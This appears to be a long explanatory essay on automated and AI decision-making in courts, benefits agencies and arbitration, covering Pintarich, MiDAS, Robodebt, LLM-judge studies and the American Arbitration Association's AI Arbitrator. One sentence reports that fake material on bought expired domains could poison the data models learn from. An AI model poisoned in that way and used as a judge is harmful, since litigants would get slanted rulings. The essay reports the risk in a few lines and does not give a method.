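The official bill summary in Plural Policy's *HB 1642* (2025) describes a stricter test than the one enacted, under which a tool's recommendation could not be the sole basis for a decision. Suppose a magistrate reads only a risk score and signs a detention order. The order would fail the stricter test, but it might meet the enacted one because a human decision-maker was involved. A defence lawyer could still argue that the magistrate did not really "make" the decision, though the enacted text does not define how much thought that takes.

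Arrests are not on the list either, so police in Virginia could arrest someone on an unchecked face match without breaking this law, though they might well violate the Constitution.

### Is a computer's letter a decision?

An Australian tax case raises the opposite problem, in which an agency denies that it decided anything. Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest, and asked the tax office to waive the interest. In December 2014 the office agreed by letter to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, described as including interest. He paid, but the office later demanded more interest, saying the letter was a mistake. An official had entered information into a system that produced letters from a template, and had not read this one before it went out.

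In Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018), a federal appeals court ruled two to one for the tax office. The majority held that a decision normally involves both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but the official had never concluded that the interest should be waived, so there was no decision to hold the tax office to.

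Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", because computers now do some or all of the work that officials used to do in their heads. People arrange their lives around official letters, and they can't tell whether anyone thought about a letter before it was sent.

Kerr has the better argument about automated systems. The majority's test worked for one mistaken letter, but when an agency removes people altogether, no official goes through the mental process the test requires. The agency could then disown favourable letters, and someone who received an unfavourable one might struggle to identify a decision to challenge.

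Parliament can solve this by statute. Australia's social security law already treats a decision by an approved computer program as the responsible official's own, but no such rule covers the whole government. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a general framework for automated decisions in November 2024. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies when they use computer programs to make decisions that significantly affect people. This requirement doesn't change what counts as a decision.

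### Debts that nobody checked

Two benefits systems show what can happen when software makes determinations and the people affected have to disprove them.

Michigan launched MiDAS, its unemployment benefits system, in October 2013. The software looked for differences between what workers and their employers had reported, and sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over weeks in which they had not worked. It then sent the worker a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If they didn't reply within about ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud. The agency demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took it from wages and tax refunds.

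The state later reviewed almost 63,000 fraud findings from the following two years:

| How the finding was made | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random, so the difference may not be due to the human reviewers. But 44% is far too high an error rate for accusations of fraud. A law that required only some human involvement would have allowed all the findings in the second row.

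Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed in a 2017 settlement to stop making fraud findings by software alone. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency that people could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. The state agreed that October to pay $20 million.

Australia's Robodebt scheme involved a simpler mistake on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared benefit records with annual income figures from the tax office. When the figures didn't match and the person provided no better evidence, the system divided the annual income equally between 26 fortnights.

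Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months with no income. Averaging gives an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, including those in which the person earned nothing. The system would classify the person as having hidden income while on benefits, although all their reports were true.

The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people, and about 381,000 of them paid a total of A$751 million. In November 2019 it conceded in Amato v Commonwealth, a Federal Court case, that averaging alone could not prove a debt. In 2021 the court approved a class action settlement that included refunds, cancelled debts and A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

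Robodebt would have been unlawful even if officers had done the calculations by hand, because they would have had no right to claim the money either. Having an officer sign each letter would therefore not have made the scheme lawful.

Both systems also treated silence as evidence of guilt. The British model protects poorly against this because most of its protection depends on people asking for human intervention or contesting the result. Those rights are little use to someone who never sees the questionnaire. A person should check the evidence before any decision takes money from people who have not responded.

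### Five tasks

The table applies the four questions to a court in the EU that uses AI, assuming the AI Act's high-risk rules have started to apply.

| Task | Does it settle someone's rights? | Reserved to a person? | Exception | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing a filing | No, if staff can redirect it | No | Narrow procedural task | An easy way to correct mistakes |
| Redacting names | No | No | Administrative work | A check for names the software missed |
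| Proposing a ruling | It may do in practice | Yes, if the judge draws strongly on it | Unlikely | A judge who works through the evidence |
| Setting bail | Yes | Yes | None for the final decision | A hearing before a judge |
| Issuing a default money judgment | Yes | Yes, unless a law authorises automation | A statute with safeguards | Notice, and a quick way to reopen the case |

**Routing a filing** is harmless only if the software does nothing else. If it rejects an appeal because it reads the date as one day too late, it has ended somebody's case, and a person should make that decision. Ranking filings by urgency also needs care, because a request for protection from a violent partner might wait for days if it is ranked too low.

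**Redacting names** depends more on accuracy than on a judge's involvement. The AI Act's preamble gives anonymising court documents as an example of administrative work that is not high-risk. But missing a protected witness's name could still put the witness in danger, so the court should measure the software's recall and have a person read the most sensitive documents.

A program that **proposes a ruling** applies law to facts, so it falls within the high-risk category. A draft that includes a proposed winner is likely to influence the outcome, even though a supplier might call it "preparatory". The judge may use the draft only if the judge actually makes the decision. If the judge signs nearly every draft within two minutes, the losing party could cite SCHUFA to argue that the draft was the decision.

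**Setting bail** is the clearest case. The European Convention on Human Rights requires that someone arrested on suspicion of a crime be brought promptly before a judge or other judicial officer. Virginia law also leaves this decision to a person. The judge may consider a score, and the defendant should be able to see and dispute it. Since February 2025, the AI Act has gone further by banning AI that relies solely on a person's profile or personality to predict whether they will commit a crime.

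Lawmakers have the most freedom to automate **default money judgments**. German law allows courts to process payment orders by machine. A debtor who objects in time can have an ordinary hearing, but one who does nothing may face an order with the same force as a default judgment. In US federal courts, under Rule 55, the clerk enters a default judgment when the claim is for a fixed sum and the judge does so in most other cases, so software could prepare the judgment but not enter it.

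A default judgment, like the debts in Michigan and Australia, depends on a person's failure to respond. The Los Angeles audit showed that courts sometimes grant such judgments on defective claims. A legislature that wants to automate these judgments should therefore require proof that the defendant received the claim, and require a person to review any case with a gap in the creditor's documents before the court orders payment.

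## Arguments for and against letting a machine give judgment

Most legal systems keep the final judgment in a case for a person. It is harder to say whether they should, partly because people who argue about it tend to run four questions together:

1. Can a machine reach correct results?
2. Can it give reasons for them?
3. Does anyone answer for the result?
4. Are the parties owed a human judge even if the machine's results are just as good?

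If a machine makes fewer mistakes than a judge, people who objected only to its mistakes have to drop their objection, but others can still object because they think a defendant is owed a human judge.

### The case for delegation

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh argued that we should evaluate an AI judge by its results, not by how it reaches them. He proposed a test in which a program and, say, ten average judges write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of experts grades the opinions without knowing which came from the program. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average judge. It needn't be perfect, because human judges aren't, but a program for a supreme court would have to match the experienced appeal judges who usually get that job.

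On questions of law, the experts ask which opinion persuades them. Volokh reasons that anyone persuaded by an opinion already thinks its result is correct. But a well-written opinion that misdescribes the evidence could also persuade the experts, so they would need to read the case file.

A program may also be too easy to persuade. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments using 20 models or set-ups as judges and models of differing ability as advocates. A court could check for this by running each test case twice, swapping the advocates between sides, and counting how often the winner changes.

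Volokh would first have the programs draft opinions for judges. If judges kept adopting the drafts, the programs could start deciding cases themselves. However, judges may adopt a draft simply because it is in front of them, so a blind panel is a better test than the adoption rate.

The practical benefits are consistency, speed and access. In *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (2023), Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues oppose automating judges but accept that legal software could make justice faster, cheaper and easier to reach for people far from a court. They compare rejecting such software entirely to withholding a new medical treatment.

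Access to the courts is the best of these arguments. Without an AI judge, someone who is owed $2,000 and can't afford to sue may get no judgment at all. Suppose 70% of such claims are good. If all the claimants give up, the wrong side wins 70% of the time. A program that got 15% of the cases wrong would be a great improvement, even if a human judge would have got only 8% wrong.

These people may not benefit from the savings, though. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, claim that the arbitration program they built and are selling cuts the cost of resolving a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000, which is still five times the value of the $2,000 claim.

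### How good the decisions are

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or not and the lower court had either followed precedent or departed from it. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried changing the prompts to make GPT-4o act more like a judge, but this did not work. The experiment measured what influenced the decisions, so it doesn't show who decided the appeal better.

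Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a problem that had a correct answer. It asked GPT-5 which state's law governed a car accident, a question 61 federal judges had already answered. GPT-5 followed the law every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers decided what counted as correct, and some of the judges were applying a flexible standard that leaves room for disagreement, but the judges also made mistakes under a firm rule.

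Eric Posner doubts that this makes a model the better judge. In an April 2026 lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that students also apply the law rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" For a fixed rule about which state's law applies, the answer might reasonably be yes, because a judge who ignores such a rule is usually making a mistake.

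Sentencing leaves more to discretion. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude models gave in two fictional cases with those of 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. This is partly expected, because running one model many times is like asking one judge many times. Defendants would still benefit from all getting the same judge. The paper measures accuracy against the judges' average sentence, so a program that copied the average would score perfectly even if the judges were too harsh as a group.

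Much of the law depends on whether somebody behaved reasonably. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions of this kind to 26 models and to human participants. The models' answers generally tracked the people's, but they were more uniform and tended to favour governments and corporations more. This tendency is a serious problem for a court, because the state or a company is often a party. The models were measured against people's opinions, which are a better standard for questions about reasonableness than for most others.

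Agreement with people is a poor standard if the people are biased. A study described in NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* had older models, including GPT-4o, act as jurors in sexual assault cases. The models were more consistent than human jurors and had a higher threshold for a guilty verdict, but they showed the same psychological biases.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), Polish judges found "cardinal errors" in models' work on a qualifying exam for a national appeal body. Newer models are much better, so these errors are a weak reason to rule out AI judges permanently.

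Even a program that is accurate on average can repeat the same mistake in every case, which a group of judges would not do. Suppose 100 judges hear 10,000 tenancy cases and ten of the judges misread a rule. They get about 1,000 cases wrong, but the other 90 apply the rule correctly, lawyers notice the conflict, and an appeal court settles it. If one program misreads the rule, it decides all 10,000 cases wrongly, and there are no conflicting decisions to alert anyone. But once somebody finds the mistake, engineers can correct the program and run all 10,000 cases again overnight. A court that relies on one program should have judges independently decide a random sample of its cases to catch such mistakes.

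### Whether its reasons are real

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that AI judges would be undesirable even if they always predicted what a good judge would decide. On this view, the predictions would come from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts, so a program could reach the right result without using the legal reasons for it.

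Volokh agrees that an AI judge would have to write opinions, but he would judge them by their quality, whatever produced them. Posner's lecture suggests another reply. He warned that a model's stated reasons may not be what motivated its decision, but he also described a gap between how human judges justify their decisions and how they really make them. The judges in the war crimes experiment were influenced by sympathy, which is unlikely to appear in a written opinion.

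People want two things from the reasons given for a judgment. An appeal court wants an argument that it can check against the law and the evidence, and a program can supply one. A losing party may also want to know what actually led to the decision, and neither a judge nor a program can be trusted to report that accurately.

One advantage of programs is that anyone with access can test them for bias by running the same case twice with one detail changed. This can't be done with a judge, who would remember the first version. For example, a tester could run 1,000 tenancy files first with a company as the landlord and then with a private person. If the landlord wins 520 cases as a company and 470 as a person, the program is favouring companies, even if every opinion reads well.

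Courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States also make law, since later judges have to follow their decisions. Valvoda and colleagues think automation is least suited to this role, because a judge in a new kind of case may have to make a controversial moral choice and justify it to the public. Most small claims raise no new legal questions, so this is a better argument for keeping human judges in appeal courts than for keeping them in every court.

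### Who answers for a wrong judgment

Judges sign their decisions, can be reversed on appeal, and can lose their jobs for serious misconduct, whereas nobody can discipline a program. But judges' accountability is limited, since litigants in England and the United States generally can't sue them over wrong decisions. A party who loses because of a mistake most needs it corrected, and an appeal court could correct a program's ruling too.

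A greater worry is that a few people would control the program. England has 3,174 judicial posts, according to Valvoda and colleagues, so a minister who wants tougher rulings has to persuade many independent people or get Parliament to change the law. If one program decided the cases, a small change to its instructions might be enough. A legislature could require the court to publish every version and every instruction, which would make the program's policy easier to inspect than a judge's attitudes. Without such a rule, the program would seriously threaten judicial independence.

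Outsiders might also influence the program. According to a speaker cited in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?*, Google computer scientists found that, for as little as $60, someone could buy expired web domains, fill them with false material and influence the data that models learn from. Volokh thinks hacking and exploitable glitches deserve more attention than conceptual objections to AI judges.

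Scantamburlo and colleagues argue that a legitimate system must give people a rational basis for trusting it and a meaningful way to act on distrust. High accuracy provides the basis for trust. To act on distrust, people must be able to find out how the system decided their case and get somebody to reconsider it.

Posner wants a person to decide even when a case is so close that either result would be defensible. He would want "a human to flip the coin", so that people could argue about the decision. Accuracy can't settle such a case, so he wants somebody the public can criticise. That is a good reason to have a named judge in important cases, but few people argue publicly about minor ones, such as a dispute over a fence.

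### Being judged by someone who could stand in your place

The law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson expect accuracy to become a weaker argument for human judgment as machines improve, so their *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) defends human judgment on other grounds. They argue that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should be subject to the effects of such decisions. A juror who convicts someone today knows that she could be a defendant next year, whereas a program can't go to prison. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots are also defendants.

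One reply is that many judges could stand in the defendant's place only in theory. A well-paid judge with a job for life is unlikely ever to face eviction or a charge of stealing food. The legislators who approve an AI court would also still be subject to its judgments.

This reply weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because a legislator who votes for a system never has to look at a particular defendant and decide whether they deserve prison. The argument is strongest for juries and serious crimes. It has little force in a dispute between two companies, since no judge could be in the position of a company.

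Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman are more concerned with what happens to the courts themselves. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), they contrast equitable justice, in which a judge uses discretion to fit the decision to the case, with codified justice, which applies standard rules in the same way to everyone. They expect AI to push courts towards codified justice, because standardised decisions are what it does well. They describe four dangers:

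- people may be unable to understand the law that governs them;
- courts may give more weight to whatever they can record as data;
- people may become disillusioned with human judges, whose failings look worse beside a machine's consistency; and
- the public may lose interest in courts in which people no longer take part.

The recent experiments provide some support. Sympathy did not affect GPT-4o's decisions, and Patel and colleagues found that models occasionally treat a variable standard as a fixed rule. Volokh's panel might not notice such a change, because experts who had read thousands of uniform opinions could come to think good opinions should look like those.

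But discretion also lets judges favour people they like. It is hard to see why a war crimes conviction should depend on whether the defendant seems sympathetic. Legislatures often choose uniform rules for this reason, as they do with fixed penalties for traffic offences. Before it buys software, a court should therefore decide how much discretion each type of case needs. Otherwise it may adopt codified justice by default.

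### A right to a human decision?

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that people have a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers four possible grounds for one:

- accuracy across the whole population;
- the interest people have in taking part and hearing reasons;
- the worry that a machine's decision is not properly reasoned or not about the individual; and
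- harm to people outside the case.

He concludes that none of them justifies a general right, and that concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination usually call for better machines. He proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court.

A forecast is well calibrated if things happen about as often as it predicts. Of 1,000 defendants to whom a program gives a 30% chance of missing court, about 300 should miss it if they are released. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because a program that gave every defendant the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless. A court would also have to ask how well the program distinguishes higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

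Huq's proposal works better for forecasts than for verdicts. A court can see whether a released defendant comes back, but it rarely learns for certain whether a convicted defendant committed the crime, so nobody can check the calibration of a program that decides guilt. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument is also strongest for verdicts of guilt, where a human decision seems worth keeping. For a decision about interest on an unpaid invoice, Huq has the better argument.

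### What people think is fair

Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested whether ordinary people consider an AI judge unfair. In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), people read about legal proceedings with either a human or an AI judge and rated how fair the procedure was. The researchers also varied whether the party got a hearing and whether people could interpret the decision.

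Study participants considered human judges fairer than AI judges. The gap in perceived fairness shrank when the AI judge held a hearing or gave an interpretable decision, and in some circumstances participants rated an AI proceeding no less fair than a human one. The gap seemed to depend more on doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than about whether the party had been heard or understood. If so, it may shrink further as people come to think AI is accurate.

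The participants read about other people's cases, and someone who has just lost custody of a child might feel differently. The researchers also measured only whether a procedure seemed fair, so an AI judge that held a friendly hearing and then ignored what people said could get a good rating.

People may come to trust AI more as they use it, but the evidence for this is weak. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it more than those who don't. The association sells AI arbitration, so it has an interest in this result, and people who already trust a tool are more likely to use it.

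### The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, and courts usually enforce the decision, called an award. The American Arbitration Association launched its AI Arbitrator for construction disputes in November 2025, with a model trained on more than 1,500 of its past awards, according to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026). The association now also offers it for other two-party commercial disputes that rely on documents alone, according to its *AI Arbitrator* page.

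The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the procedure:

1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500. The other side has ten business days to agree to the AI process, and if it refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.
2. The parties file their arguments and evidence, with ten business days for each round.
3. The program summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal sources, and the parties can comment on the summaries.
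4. The program picks a human arbitrator from the association's list. A party can object on grounds such as bias.
5. The program drafts an award, and the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it.
6. The arbitrator signs the award, normally within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

The parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which the arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and finalises. But the association's website describes the program as a tool that makes no decisions on its own. Which description is more accurate depends on how often arbitrators change the drafts. The website doesn't give that figure or the number of awards. In March, Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* noted that the association had published no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the case.

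The $2,500 fee covers both the association's costs and the arbitrator's pay. Even if all of it went to an arbitrator who charged $500 an hour, it would pay for only five hours of work. That could be enough for a simple dispute over an unpaid invoice, but not for one with several thousand pages of building records.

The association advertises that cases cost 35–45% less and are resolved 20–25% faster. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports a more ambitious projection of an award in 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, about 44% faster at the midpoints. Parties who use all their time would take 40 business days, or eight weeks, to file the response and three rounds of submissions. An award within 45 days therefore depends on the parties filing early, unless the association starts counting later.

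In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report), the lawyer Omer Er warns that training a program on past awards could entrench old biases and suppress new legal arguments. An arbitrator who starts from the program's draft may not notice an argument that is missing from it. The parties can't point out the omission, because they never see the draft award or the program's analysis of the key issues.

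A newer Canadian service, aiADR, gives the program a larger role. ADR Chambers (2026) launched it in August for disputes over small sums. The program makes findings of law and fact and reaches a decision. A human arbitrator then confirms that the reasoning is sound. An arbitrator who only checks the reasoning could approve a plausible award they would not have made themselves.

### When parties challenge an award

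The best-known court challenges involve human arbitrators accused of relying too much on AI, not the association's AI Arbitrator. In ARIHQ v. Santé Québec, a Canadian judge annulled an award in April 2026 because the arbitrator had cited legal sources that did not exist. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award because of AI-generated reasoning, and reports that an AI tool had invented every legal citation. The judge gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026).

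Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* explains that the judge objected to the arbitrator's reliance on invented sources, not to the use of AI as such. An arbitrator who let a better program decide the whole case might have gone undetected if the citations were real.

LaPaglia v. Valve Corp. shows how hard it is to prove delegation when there are no such mistakes. After losing a case against Valve, LaPaglia alleged that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. According to Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration*, his evidence included a 29-page award that arrived soon after the final written arguments, signs of AI writing, and the arbitrator's wish to finish before a trip. A federal court in California dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, so it never decided whether the arbitrator had done anything wrong.

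Someone who challenged an award from the AI Arbitrator would have an advantage over LaPaglia, because it is already known that a program wrote the first draft. Comparing that draft with the award would show what the arbitrator changed, although a small number of changes wouldn't prove carelessness. Under the rules, however, the parties agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff as witnesses, and the association can withhold documents it considers confidential. The association should give both sides the draft along with the final award so that they can make the comparison.

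### Consent and appeal

A party can give up a claim to a human judge by consenting to a machine's judgment, but consent doesn't make the result more accurate. An appeal can correct mistakes, and it makes somebody responsible for correcting them.

| | Is consent real? | What can an appeal correct? | Should a machine decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration between businesses | Usually, if either side can refuse after the dispute has begun | Very little | Yes, if the parties know how much a person reviews |
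| Small claims | Not for the defendant, who didn't choose to be sued | Most mistakes, if the law allows a new hearing | Perhaps, with a free new hearing before a judge |
| Criminal trial | Seldom | Mainly legal errors and unfairness | No |

The parties to an arbitration have already accepted that courts will not correct most mistakes. Under the association's rules, as in much ordinary arbitration, the arbitrator can later fix clerical or calculation errors but can't reconsider the decision. Businesses that choose the AI version therefore give up less than litigants would if a machine decided their case in court. They can also sensibly try the system by asking for a non-binding award. Consent means much less when a company puts arbitration in the standard terms that every customer has to accept. The association deals with this fairly well by letting the other side refuse the AI process after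 a claim is filed.

In small claims, the right to a new hearing matters most, but it helps only those who use it. Suppose a program makes 500 wrong decisions, half against companies and half against individuals. If companies appeal 80% of the time and individuals 10%, and every appeal succeeds, 50 wrong decisions against companies remain, compared with 225 against individuals. The system as a whole then favors companies, even though the program was impartial. An appeal should therefore be free and take one click. A judge should also check a sample of the cases in which an individual lost to a company and didn't appeal.

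Valvoda and colleagues discuss a proposal to automate the lower courts and keep human judges for appeals. This would let experienced judges continue developing the law, but only if enough unusual cases reached them. The program would need to send them any new kind of case, even if nobody appealed.

Government courts also depend on public confidence in a way that private arbitration does not. *In Opinion Footnote, 5th Circuit Calls Out Trial Judge's AI Use* (Legal Tech Monitor, February 2026) reported a US appeals court's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". The judges were also concerned that the public might think federal judges were outsourcing their decisions.

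In criminal trials, neither consent nor appeal would protect the defendant well enough. A defendant who has waited months in jail might accept an AI trial tomorrow rather than a human one next year, regardless of how good the program is. Appeal courts generally don't hear the witnesses again, so they would have to rely on the program's assessment of which witnesses were credible. A full retrial before a jury would solve that problem, but a defendant the program had wrongly convicted might spend more months in prison waiting for it.
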